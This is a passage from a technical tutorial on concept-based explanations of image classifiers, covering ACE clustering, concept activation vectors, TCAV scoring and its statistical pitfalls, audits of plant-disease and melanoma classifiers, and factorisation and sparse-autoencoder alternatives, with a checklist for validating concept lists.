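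The paper gives these conditions after describing the cut to 40 pieces, but the counts must refer to the clusters before that cut, because no cluster could have more than 50 pieces after it.

The conditions remove accidental clusters, such as many copies of a patch of grass from one photograph, but they can also remove a shortcut. About a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs had a copyright tag, which would mean about ten images in a sample of 50. If each tag produced one piece at each of the three resolutions, the cluster would have 30 pieces from ten images and would fail all three conditions. ACE would not report the tag, even if it decided all ten predictions. A user who suspects a shortcut like this can loosen the conditions, or run ACE only on a suspicious group of images that SpRAy has found.

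### Turning a concept into a direction

To score a concept, ACE first represents it as a vector in the network's activation space, called a concept activation vector (CAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) introduced CAVs for concepts that a person defines by collecting examples, such as photographs of striped objects. ACE uses its own clusters as the examples.

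The user trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept's pieces from the activations of random images. It looks for a vector $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$v \cdot a + b > 0 \ \text{ for the concept}, \qquad v \cdot a + b < 0 \ \text{ for random images}$$

The CAV is the vector $v$ scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept. These classifiers rarely separate the sets perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts their usual accuracy at 80 to 95%.

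That accuracy is worth measuring on examples left out of the training. If it is close to 50%, the layer doesn't separate the concept from random images, and a score based on the CAV means very little. Kim and colleagues also sorted other images by the cosine of the angle between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstripe suits. A user can sort new photographs in the same way to check whether the CAV for police lettering ranks photographs with that lettering highest.

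In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) compute a CAV without training a linear classifier. They take the direction from the mean of all the activations to the mean of the concept's activations. This was about 46 times faster on average than using the classifier, and the CAVs separated concepts from random images about equally well. They recommend at least 60 examples per concept, more than the 40 that ACE keeps by default.

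### The TCAV score

The next step is to measure what happens to the class score when an image's activations move slightly along the CAV. Let $a(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ in the chosen layer, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns activations into the score for class $k$. The directional derivative is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k\bigl(a(x) + \varepsilon v\bigr) - h_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr) \cdot v$$

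Suppose the layer had only two activations and the CAV were $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the gradient for one police van is $(2, -1)$, the derivative is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$, so a small step along the CAV raises the "police van" score. If the gradient for another van is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, the derivative is $-0.4 + 0.3 = -0.1$, and the same step lowers the score.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative:

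$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in the class}}$$

If 46 of 50 images have a positive derivative, the score is 0.92. The size of the derivatives doesn't affect the score, as these two invented concepts show.

| Concept | Derivative in 46 images | Derivative in 4 images | TCAV score | Mean derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | −5 | 0.92 | −0.40 |
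| B | 5 | −0.001 | 0.92 | 4.60 |

Concept B raises the class score strongly in almost every image. Concept A has practically no effect in most images and a large negative effect in a few, yet it gets the same TCAV score. "Important" in ACE's output therefore means that the effect has a consistent direction, even if it is negligible in size. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size. The code already computes the derivatives, so a user can easily report their mean next to the score.

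The derivative also measures something different from a LIME coefficient. LIME hides a patch of snow and compares the outputs. TCAV leaves the image intact and measures the response to a very small step, which does not necessarily predict what would happen if the feature disappeared.

The choice of layer also affects how informative the TCAV score can be. After the last convolutional layer of Inception-v3, the network only averages each grid and takes a weighted sum. The gradient of the class score is therefore the same for every image, so all the derivatives for a given CAV are equal and its TCAV score must be 0 or 1. Scores in between can only come from averaging over several CAVs. Two more blocks follow mixed_8, so the gradient there differs between images and the score can carry some information.

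### Comparing with random CAVs

Even a set of images with nothing in common produces a CAV, so a single high score could be an accident of which random images the linear classifier was trained on. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeated the training many times, typically 500, with different random images each time, and used a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differed from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an older network, "dotted" got a high score for the class "zebra", and the test correctly rejected it.

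The value 0.5 comes from a symmetry. If both sets of images are random, swapping them reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so the scores average 0.5 in the long run. With a limited number of random sets the average can be somewhat different. Nicolson and colleagues therefore use the measured mean over random CAVs as the baseline. For $n$ CAVs of each kind, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{T}_{\text{random}}}{\sqrt{\left(s_{\text{concept}}^2 + s_{\text{random}}^2\right)/n}}$$

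where $\bar{T}$ is a mean TCAV score and $s$ is a standard deviation. Suppose 20 CAVs for police lettering have a mean score of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while 20 random CAVs have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Then $t$ is about 4.7. With 25 concepts to test, a 5% threshold would let through more than one meaningless concept on average. Dividing the threshold by 25 prevents this and requires a $t$ of about 3.5 here, which the lettering still passes.

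A concept can pass the test without being important. With 500 CAVs of each kind instead of 20, and the same standard deviations, even a mean score of 0.53 would be significant at the 5% level for a single concept. When Schmalwasser and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-v3 with standard CAVs, they got 22 relevant concepts for police vans, 24 for lionfish and 18 for zebras. If they used the published 25 clusters, the filters removed very little.

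The test also doesn't account for the error from sampling only some images of the class. Every CAV is scored on the same images, so adding CAVs doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the class as a whole. For 46 positive derivatives in 50 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.97. Scoring the concepts on a few hundred images of the class would narrow the interval and take little extra compute.

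For ACE, random pieces cut from the same photographs would be a stricter baseline than whole random images, because a CAV that separates pieces from whole photographs may partly encode the grey around the pieces.

### Whether people can recognise the concepts

A reviewer can use a concept only if they can tell what it is. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with 30 participants. In the first experiment, each question showed six images, and participants had to pick the one that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE, and 15 used hand-labelled concepts. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17% for guessing. The scores for both kinds of concept are so close to 100% that the difference between them hardly matters.

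In the second experiment, participants saw four pieces of the same concept and four random pieces from images of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym of it, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

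The image pieces in a cluster look alike, but people agree much less about what they have in common. This is a problem for an audit because reviewers rely on a concept's name to decide whether the classifier should be using it. One reviewer might call a cluster "wheel" and accept it, while another sees the strip of road under each wheel. It's sensible to have two people name the concepts independently before anyone discusses the scores.

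The participants probably also had an easier task than a typical user. In the *ConceptExplainer* study (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), ten people who were not experts in deep learning freely browsed ACE's concepts for GoogLeNet. They understood most of the concepts at a glance, but some had no uniform pattern and sometimes left them stuck. Ghorbani and colleagues also saw incoherent concepts, but never among the five most important for any of their 100 classes.

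### Whether high-scoring concepts affect predictions

These tests with people don't show that the classifier uses the concepts, so Ghorbani and colleagues also altered images and measured the accuracy. They took 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes, cut them up as before, and assigned each piece to the concept with the most similar examples. Then they added concepts one at a time, starting with the highest TCAV score, and separately removed them in the same order. Adding the top five concepts brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

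This is good evidence that the top concepts together contain much of what the network needs. It is weaker evidence for the ranking, because the paper doesn't report how much of each image the five concepts cover. They may include large pieces showing most of the object, and removing most of the object would make almost any classifier fail. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted results for random and reversed orders, but neither comparison controls for area. The figures are also averages over 100 classes, so someone auditing "police van" can't use them to judge whether the third concept on the list matters.

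In another test, the ACE researchers scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image and asked the network to classify the result. They made 100 such images for each class. The network named the right class more than 80% of the time for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% of the time for over half of all the classes tested. The paper gives the chance level as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it should be 0.1%, which is still far below these results.

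The scattered pieces have no sensible arrangement, so in these cases the network can recognise the class from loose parts and textures. Jerseys seemed to be enough for "basketball" and patches of skin for "zebra". In the remaining classes, where accuracy was 40% or lower, the network may need the parts in their proper places, or ACE may have missed something the network uses. The test doesn't show how much the network relies on the same pieces when it classifies a complete photograph.

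Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the TCAV score itself by adding a shortcut to the training images. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. In one network's training data the caption always matched the class, and in the other three networks' data they replaced some captions with random words. To find out which networks relied on the captions, they measured accuracy on pictures without captions.

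Judging by their accuracy, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognize cabs, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate on pictures without captions, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher. It was hard to tell from attribution maps which feature mattered more. Fifty crowd workers who looked at gradient-based maps of two of the networks picked the more important feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

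This test is small, with only three classes and four networks, but it compares the score with behaviour that the researchers had measured independently. It doesn't test whether ACE can find a shortcut, because Kim and colleagues supplied the examples of captions themselves, whereas ACE would first have had to cut the captions out cleanly and group them together.

### Reading the output for police vans

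For each concept, ACE displays some of the stretched pieces along with the photographs they came from. A reviewer should look at both, because a stretched piece on a grey background can be hard to recognise.

For police vans, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the tyres and the police markings were among the most important concepts, while the asphalt was not important. ACE found the asphalt because it appears in almost every photograph of a police van. The clustering finds whatever is common in the class, and only the score measures the classifier's response, so the asphalt cluster alone would be no reason for concern.

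The markings are clearly an appropriate reason to answer "police van". The tyres are harder to judge. They belong to the van, so they aren't a background shortcut, but an ambulance has them too. If the classifier often confused police vans with ambulances, the reviewer would want to know whether it was giving too little weight to the markings.

The original paper doesn't give the scores of these concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues list the four highest scores for each of three classes in their rerun, but don't name the concepts.

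| Class | Standard CAVs | FastCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Police van | 0.78, 0.77, 0.76, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 |
| Lionfish | 0.73, 0.73, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.78, 0.75, 0.69, 0.68 |
| Zebra | 0.66, 0.61, 0.58, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.67, 0.60, 0.59 |

The leading scores within a class are close together. For police vans, the first and fourth differ by 0.08, while changing how the CAVs were computed moved the top score by 0.10, so the order among the top few is weak evidence of their relative importance. Comparing scores between classes is also risky. Stripes are surely at least as useful for recognising a zebra as lettering is for a police van, yet the top zebra score is lower.

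A score of 0.78 also means that the derivative is negative in about 22% of the images. One participant in Huang and colleagues' study noticed that the letters of "police" counted against the class in some photographs of police vans and wanted to know why. This is consistent with a high score for the class as a whole, but ACE's output doesn't explain it.

### Reading the output for other classes

When ACE ranked jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues counted how many training images contained a jersey. A reviewer who finds a doubtful concept near the top of the ranking can likewise count how often it occurs in the class and in the most similar classes. A jersey appears in 96% of basketball photographs, which helps the classifier rule out a zebra but would hardly help it rule out another team sport whose players wear jerseys. The reviewer can use the counts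 to see where a shortcut could have come from and to choose photographs to test, such as a basketball lying on an empty court.

ACE can list the same background as several concepts. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. A reviewer who judges the concepts one at a time might treat each of these as minor, so it helps to group the list by theme first.

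Low scores are also worth checking, because a score well below 0.5 means that the concept usually lowers the class score. In GoogLeNet, Huang and colleagues found that most concepts for "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, had a negative influence, and that tiger stripes had the most negative influence. They looked at 11 images labeled "tiger cat" that the network had classified as tigers, and all 11 appeared to show tigers. The labels were wrong, so it would have been a mistake to stop the classifier from using stripes.

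A concept can also be appropriate for one class but not another. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). A type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade had a relatively high score for grade 1. Consistent with this, the network often put grade 1 cases in grade 2. An eye doctor who saw the results said she would want the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The aneurysms are a real sign of the disease, so a reviewer who only checked for irrelevant backgrounds would have accepted them.

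### An audit of a plant-disease classifier

Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) used ACE to audit a plant disease classifier in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*. They trained Inception-v3 on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,323 photographs of leaves from 14 crops. Its 38 classes include both healthy and diseased leaves. The network reached 95% accuracy on held-out images from the same collection.

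A plant expert would accept many of the high-scoring concepts. For black rot, spots of disease scored much higher than unaffected parts of the leaf. For healthy blueberry leaves, pieces of leaf scored high and the background scored low. Amara and colleagues also found that leaf pieces with different vein patterns scored 1.0 in several healthy classes. They take this as a sign that the network had learned to identify species by their veins, as botanists do. That may be right, but the same pieces also show the leaf's colour and surface, and ACE can't show which of these features the network responds to.

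Other concepts suggested that the classifier relied on shortcuts. Apple scab photographs had a uniform light purple background, while photographs of tomato leaves with spider mites had a darker, grey-brown one, and both backgrounds were among the important concepts for their classes. The shadows that leaves cast on the surface behind them were also important concepts, in both diseased and healthy classes. A dark shadow could resemble the dark patches of a disease such as black rot.

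The background mattered for apple scab but not for healthy blueberry, so checking one class is not enough. A full audit of this classifier takes 38 runs of ACE, one for each class.

The evidence for these shortcuts is suggestive but not conclusive. Amara and colleagues interpret a TCAV score of 1 as a sign that a concept was highly influential, but it only means that every derivative was positive. A purple background could have a score of 1 and still barely change the output. They didn't replace any backgrounds or remove any shadows to measure the effect.

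Amara and colleagues also looked at the classes with the worst results. The network found only 59% of the cases of early blight in tomatoes, for example, and 74% of apple scab cases. In the classes with the lowest recall (the share of a class's images that the network identifies) and F1 scores (which combine recall with precision), the most important concepts were mostly backgrounds. They conclude that the network's reliance on background contributed to the errors.

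One difficulty with this explanation is that the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a background specific to one class should have raised the accuracy for that class. The background would cause errors on this test set only if several classes shared it or if it varied within a class. It's also possible that the network relied on the background because the symptoms in these classes were hard to learn or the examples were too few. More photographs of the symptoms would help in that case, whereas a shared background would require photographs of the same diseases against different surfaces. To tell which applies, one could paste the misclassified leaves onto backgrounds from other classes and check whether the predictions depend on the leaf or the background.

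## When the concepts found by ACE mislead

The audit of the plant-disease classifier left open whether the classifier used the suspicious concepts ACE listed. ACE's concept lists are uncertain because the method can group image pieces badly, so that a shortcut never appears in the list, and because it can give a well-formed concept a misleading score.

### Faults in the clusters

ACE compares pieces by their activations, but stretched pieces on a grey background are unlike anything in the training data. Grey patches alone can drive a classifier's output, as they did in Agarwal and Nguyen's test of LIME's samples. Two pieces can therefore land in the same cluster just because their outlines against the grey are similar. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportions. To test a cluster, a user can fill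 its pieces with a single colour, keep their outlines, and run them through the network again. If the blank shapes still fall in the same cluster, the cluster probably reflects outlines more than content.

Some clusters have no theme that a person can see. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute these to errors in the segmentation, clustering or similarity measure, and add that things the network treats as similar may not look similar to people.

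A cluster can get a low score because it is mixed, so their reply that such clusters never reached the top five is not very reassuring for someone looking for shortcuts. Suppose half of a cluster shows copyright tags and half shows grass, and the two correspond to perpendicular directions in the activations. The CAV then points roughly halfway between them. If a unit step towards "tag" changes the class score by 2 and a unit step towards "grass" changes it by −2, a step along the CAV changes it by $(2-2)/\sqrt{2} = 0$. The tag has a strong effect on the class score, but the mixed concept that contains it ranks near the bottom of the list.

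Duplicate concepts, such as the three kinds of sea, cause a different problem. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently. If a user tests the importance of each one by removing it alone, the other two may make up for its absence, and all three will look dispensable.

The rules for discarding rare clusters can also discard fairly common shortcuts. With three pieces per photograph, a tag has to appear in at least 17 of the 50 photographs to be kept. A tag that occurs in 20% of the class reaches that number in only about 1.4% of random samples. Using more photographs doesn't help, because the thresholds grow with the sample.

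### Layers that disagree

A user who computes CAVs for the same concept in two layers might expect them to mean the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues made this precise. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. A CAV $v_1$ in the earlier layer and a CAV $v_2$ in the later one are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

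In other words, a step along $v_1$ must always produce the same step along $v_2$. They prove that this is possible only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period $v_1$. The common ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not meet this condition. Raising its input from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 leaves the output at 0.

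The theorem matters less than how often the layers give contradictory scores, because nobody needs exact equality for every input and the TCAV score uses only the sign of the effect. Nicolson and colleagues also measured this frequency, using a synthetic dataset they built called Elements. Each image contains four objects of various colours, shapes and textures, and the classes are combinations such as "solid red squares". For that class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Poor CAVs don't explain the contradiction, since the shape CAVs were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested.

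To summarise such disagreements, they count the layers $L_+$, out of $L$, in which the score lies above the average for random CAVs, and compute

$$\left|\,2\left(\frac{L_+}{L} - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right|$$

This equals 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.84 | 0.87 |
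| Even split between layers | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The ImageNet figures come from only six classes and 16 concepts. Still, if layers disagree substantially on about one in seven combinations of class and concept, an ACE list of 20 concepts will probably contain a few whose direction of influence depends on the layer. ACE as published uses a single layer, so users can't see this disagreement.

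### One CAV can carry several concepts

People name a CAV after the examples that produced it, but it may also represent other things. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if images containing that concept always lie further along the CAV than images without it.

They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all colours and shapes occurred together equally often. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. They measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle", which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was not positive in the network trained on the first version, and it was slightly positive in the network trained on the second. In the network trained on the third,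 it was almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept.

Even the small association was enough to mislead. Colour is irrelevant to the class "striped triangles", and for the network trained on the first version, only stripes and triangles scored high. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too.

The reason is that the TCAV score ignores size. Suppose the class score responds to the triangle direction $t$ and to nothing else that the red CAV contains. If the cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.3, we can write

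$$v_{\text{red}} = 0.3\,t + 0.95\,u$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $t$ and has no effect on the score. The derivative along $v_{\text{red}}$ is then 0.3 times the derivative along $t$. It has the same sign in every image, so "red" gets exactly the same TCAV score as "triangle".

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use red, because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. Many of those triangles must have had other colours, so the network didn't need red, but it may still have used red as extra evidence. Every red object in the training set was a triangle, so the network could have learned to treat red as evidence of a triangle. Testing it on a red striped square would help to settle this, because a network that had learned this should give the square a raised score for triangle.

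Entanglement is a particular problem when checking for shortcuts, because shortcuts correlate with their class. If nearly all wolves in the training data stand on snow, the network may represent wolves and snow in similar directions, and "snow" will then get a high score for "wolf" even if the network relies only on the animal.

Concepts that exclude each other affect each other's CAVs. In Elements, the CAVs for different colours often had negative similarity, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

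### CAVs that depend on position

A CAV can also represent a concept only in a certain part of the image. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if images with the concept in one place always lie further along it than images with the concept somewhere else. In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid with several numbers at each position, so the user can arrange the CAV in the same grid and compute its length at each position $(i, j)$:

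$$n_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{ijd}^2}$$

Where this spatial norm is close to zero, that part of the image contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score.

When the example images had stripes only on the left or only on the right, the norms were high on that side. The researchers then tested a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". The CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left got high scores for this class, while the scores of those for the right often didn't differ significantly from the scores of random CAVs. A user whose example images happened to have stripes on the right could have concluded that stripes didn't matter.

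ACE makes this hard to investigate because it stretches every piece to fill the frame, so a small tag from the corner becomes a large one in the middle. To keep the tag's position, a user can grey out everything else in the original photographs and build the CAV from those images.

### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied all of this to a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma in skin photographs (AUC 0.91). They tested 12 clinical concepts labelled by experts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. They also labelled three possible shortcuts themselves: dark corners from a circular aperture, black borders, and rulers. For each concept, they used 70 example images and trained 30 CAVs.

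At first the researchers used random skin images as the negative examples, and the clinical CAVs separated the concept from these images with only 50–65% accuracy. They then used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, which raised the accuracy to 60–75%. Irregular features now got high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope, and many of the scores agreed across layers. The researchers could easily have stopped there and reported that the network reasoned like a doctor.

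The similarities between the CAVs showed why that would have been premature. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The two concepts are opposites, yet their CAVs were each other's closest match. This pattern disappeared when the negative images were random. It probably arose because both CAVs used the same negative set, images without vascular structures, so both may have represented little more than the presence of such structures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. To isolate irregularity, it would make more sense to use irregular structures as positive examples and regular ones as negatives.

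The TCAV scores looked much the same whether or not the CAVs were accurate, so a plausible score is no evidence that a CAV represents its label.

The CAVs for the possible shortcuts were 80–90% accurate, but their results were inconclusive too. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than a percentage point. The evidence that dark corners had an influence was weak. The CAV for black borders responded mainly to the top of the image, and randomly flipping the example images made it more accurate. Even a careful analysis with labelled examples did not establish whether this classifier relied on rulers, and ACE works without those labels.

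### Sensitivity to a direction and use of a concept

The derivative along a CAV measures less than most users assume, even when the CAV is clean. It doesn't show how much of the concept real images contain, and a classifier can be very sensitive to a concept that never varies in practice.

In one late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAV for "striped" had a positive influence on both "tiger" and "leopard". Leopards have spots, so stripes can't be why the network recognises them. The CAV probably represented something broader, such as patterned fur.

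To estimate use, we also need the amount of the concept in each image. Let $\bar a$ be the average activations of a set of comparison images and $v$ the CAV. The amount in image $x$ is

$$c(x) = \bigl(a(x) - \bar a\bigr)\cdot v$$

and the effect of taking it away is

$$\Delta(x) = h_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr) - h_k\bigl(a(x) - c(x)\,v\bigr)$$

where $h_k$ turns activations into the score for class $k$. If the score changes roughly linearly, $\Delta$ is the amount times the derivative. Here are two invented concepts for police vans.

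| Concept | Derivative | Amount in a typical image | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Police lettering | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Both derivatives are positive, so both concepts could have a TCAV score of 1, and ranking them by the size of the derivative would put stripes first. But only the lettering contributes much to the score of real photographs.

### Factorising the activations

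Later methods replace ACE's clusters with a decomposition in which the amounts come built in. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, treats extracting concepts as dictionary learning, which means finding a small set of directions whose combinations reproduce the activations. If the rows of a matrix $A$ hold the activations of many image pieces, the aim is

$$A \approx U W^\top$$

where each column of $W$ is a concept and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a piece contains. In these terms, k-means is an extreme case that allows each piece exactly one concept. A piece that shows a wheel on snow has to go into either the wheel cluster or the snow cluster.

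ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) instead uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which only requires that no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative. The same piece can then be 0.7 wheel and 0.4 snow. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) explains that the user can also convert the concepts back into activations and pass them to the rest of the network. To remove a concept, the user only has to set its column of $U$ to zero.

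CRAFT, which Fel helped to develop, factorises the activations of square crops, so it doesn't place superpixels on grey backgrounds as ACE does. It can also split a concept into finer ones by factorising again. To score each concept, it varies the amounts of all the concepts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output comes from that concept, including its interactions with the others. Unlike the TCAV score, this score depends on the size of the effect.

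ICE and CRAFT choose concepts that reproduce the activations, without regard to the prediction. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) show in *FACE* why the reconstructed activations can then give a different prediction. If the last layer multiplies the activations by weights $W_h$, an error $\delta$ in the reconstruction changes the class scores by $W_h\delta$. An error of 0.1 in one activation with a weight of 30 changes a score by 3, which is enough to multiply the odds between two classes by about 20. In one test, they took images that a ResNet-34 had classified with 100% accuracy and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction. The network then classified only 40% of the "train" images correctly.

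FACE adds a penalty for such changes. If $p$ contains the class probabilities for the original activations and $q$ those for the reconstruction, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns it into a limit on how far they can differ:

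$$\sum_k |p_k - q_k| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

On ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.220, so the sum of the differences was at most 0.66 on average, out of a possible 2. This guarantee is fairly loose, but FACE's reconstructions preserved the top label in every class tested.

Bhusal and colleagues also compared the methods, including ACE, by removing or adding concepts in order of importance. The deletion score is higher if accuracy falls quickly as concepts are removed, and the insertion score is higher if accuracy recovers quickly as they are added back.

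| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.577 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 |

They describe ACE as substantially worse than the factorisation methods on both scores, but ACE's deletion score on ImageNet is only slightly above ICE's. The comparison also favours factorisation, because it defines both scores by changing the amounts in $U$, which ACE doesn't have. Still, the gap in insertion scores is large enough that ACE probably does capture less of what the network needs.

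It is less clear that the new penalty explains FACE's lead. For ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-5}$. In a test of different values, the divergence was 0.302 at every setting from $10^{-25}$, which effectively switches the penalty off, to $10^{-5}$, and it was higher at every larger setting. The starting values may matter more. For the class "golf", using structured starting values instead of random ones cut the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92.

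Preserving the prediction also doesn't guarantee that the individual concepts are right, since different choices of $U$ and $W$ can give the same product. The three factorisation methods found different top concepts for a "grey hair" classifier: the hair for CRAFT, the forehead for ICE, and the facial features for FACE. An auditor would accept a classifier that relied on hair but object to one that judged hair colour from a person's face, so the choice of method could decide the outcome of the audit. FACE's better scores make its result somewhat more credible, but editing the hair and the face separately to see how each edit affects the prediction would give much better evidence.

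### Sparse autoencoders

Since 2025, much of the work on extracting concepts from vision models has used sparse autoencoders, another form of dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more concepts than the layer has activations, and it reconstructs each input's activations from a small number of those concepts. Users typically train one on images from all classes together, so it doesn't need ACE's rules for discarding clusters that are rare within a class.

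The main problem is that two training runs can find different concepts. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports this for large vision models, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) supports it with theory.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on two general-purpose vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models. They trained each autoencoder from three random seeds, matched the concepts between runs, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. A standard autoencoder for CLIP had 12,288 concepts, but only about 4,000 of them had an average similarity above 0.7 with their matches in the other runs. An auditor who picked one of the autoencoder's concepts at random would have about a one in three chance of picking one that recurred.

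A standard autoencoder estimates the amounts of all concepts in a single pass. Choi and colleagues instead solve a small optimisation problem for each input, which takes more computation but raised the number of recurring concepts to about 9,000. The similarity between runs averaged 0.84 across all four models, 17.6% above the average of six existing designs. In synthetic data with known concepts, methods whose runs agreed more tended to recover more of the true concepts (a correlation of 0.90). So recurrence is decent evidence that a concept is real, though the researchers haven't tested their method on very large models.

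Agreement between runs is evidence of stable concepts only if the runs could have disagreed. *Archetypal SAE* proposed stabilising the concepts by keeping them within the range of the data, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that its runs all began with the same concepts. On DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits, the distance between two runs was 0.433 for an ordinary autoencoder with random starts and 0.243 for the archetypal one. Giving the ordinary autoencoder the same fixed start reduced its distance to 0.068. The shared start therefore accounts for the apparent stability, at least for this class of images.

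### Checks on a concept list

Most of these faults leave traces that a user can look for. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, comparing related concepts and plotting the spatial norms. A fuller routine for ACE would be:

1. Repeat ACE with new photographs of the class and new starting centres for k-means. Match the concepts between runs by the similarity of their CAVs, and note how often each one recurs.
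2. Score each concept in at least three layers. If the scores fall on both sides of the random baseline, report the direction of influence as unresolved.
3. Train about 30 CAVs per concept with different random negative images. Then change the kind of negative image, for example from random photographs to photographs of the most similar class. A concept whose score depends on this choice needs a more precise definition.
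4. Compute the similarities between all the CAVs, and between each CAV and one for the class itself. Merge near-duplicates before judging their importance. If opposites look alike, the CAVs don't mean what their labels suggest.
5. Remove each important concept from the activations of real images and measure $\Delta$. Do the same with random CAVs for comparison.

A concept that fails to recur may still be harmful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the recurring features of sparse autoencoders carry most of the signal relevant to predictions, while the others have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. But a tag that appears in 2% of images is also a rare surface pattern, and it may decide the predictions for those images.

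Removal can mislead too, because removing a CAV that entangles two concepts removes both. A user can check for this by including images that contain only one of the two concepts. Suppose a user removes the "snow" CAV from the husky and wolf classifier and records the average fall in the "wolf" score. These invented figures show what to expect if the CAV represents snow and the classifier relies on it, and if the CAV mostly represents wolves instead.

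| Photographs | CAV represents snow | CAV represents wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wolves on grass | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Huskies on snow | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The two cases look identical if the user only tests images of wolves on snow. If the results resemble the last column, the user can train a new CAV with wolves on snow as the positive examples and wolves on grass as the negative ones. Both sets then contain wolves, so the CAV has to represent the difference in background.

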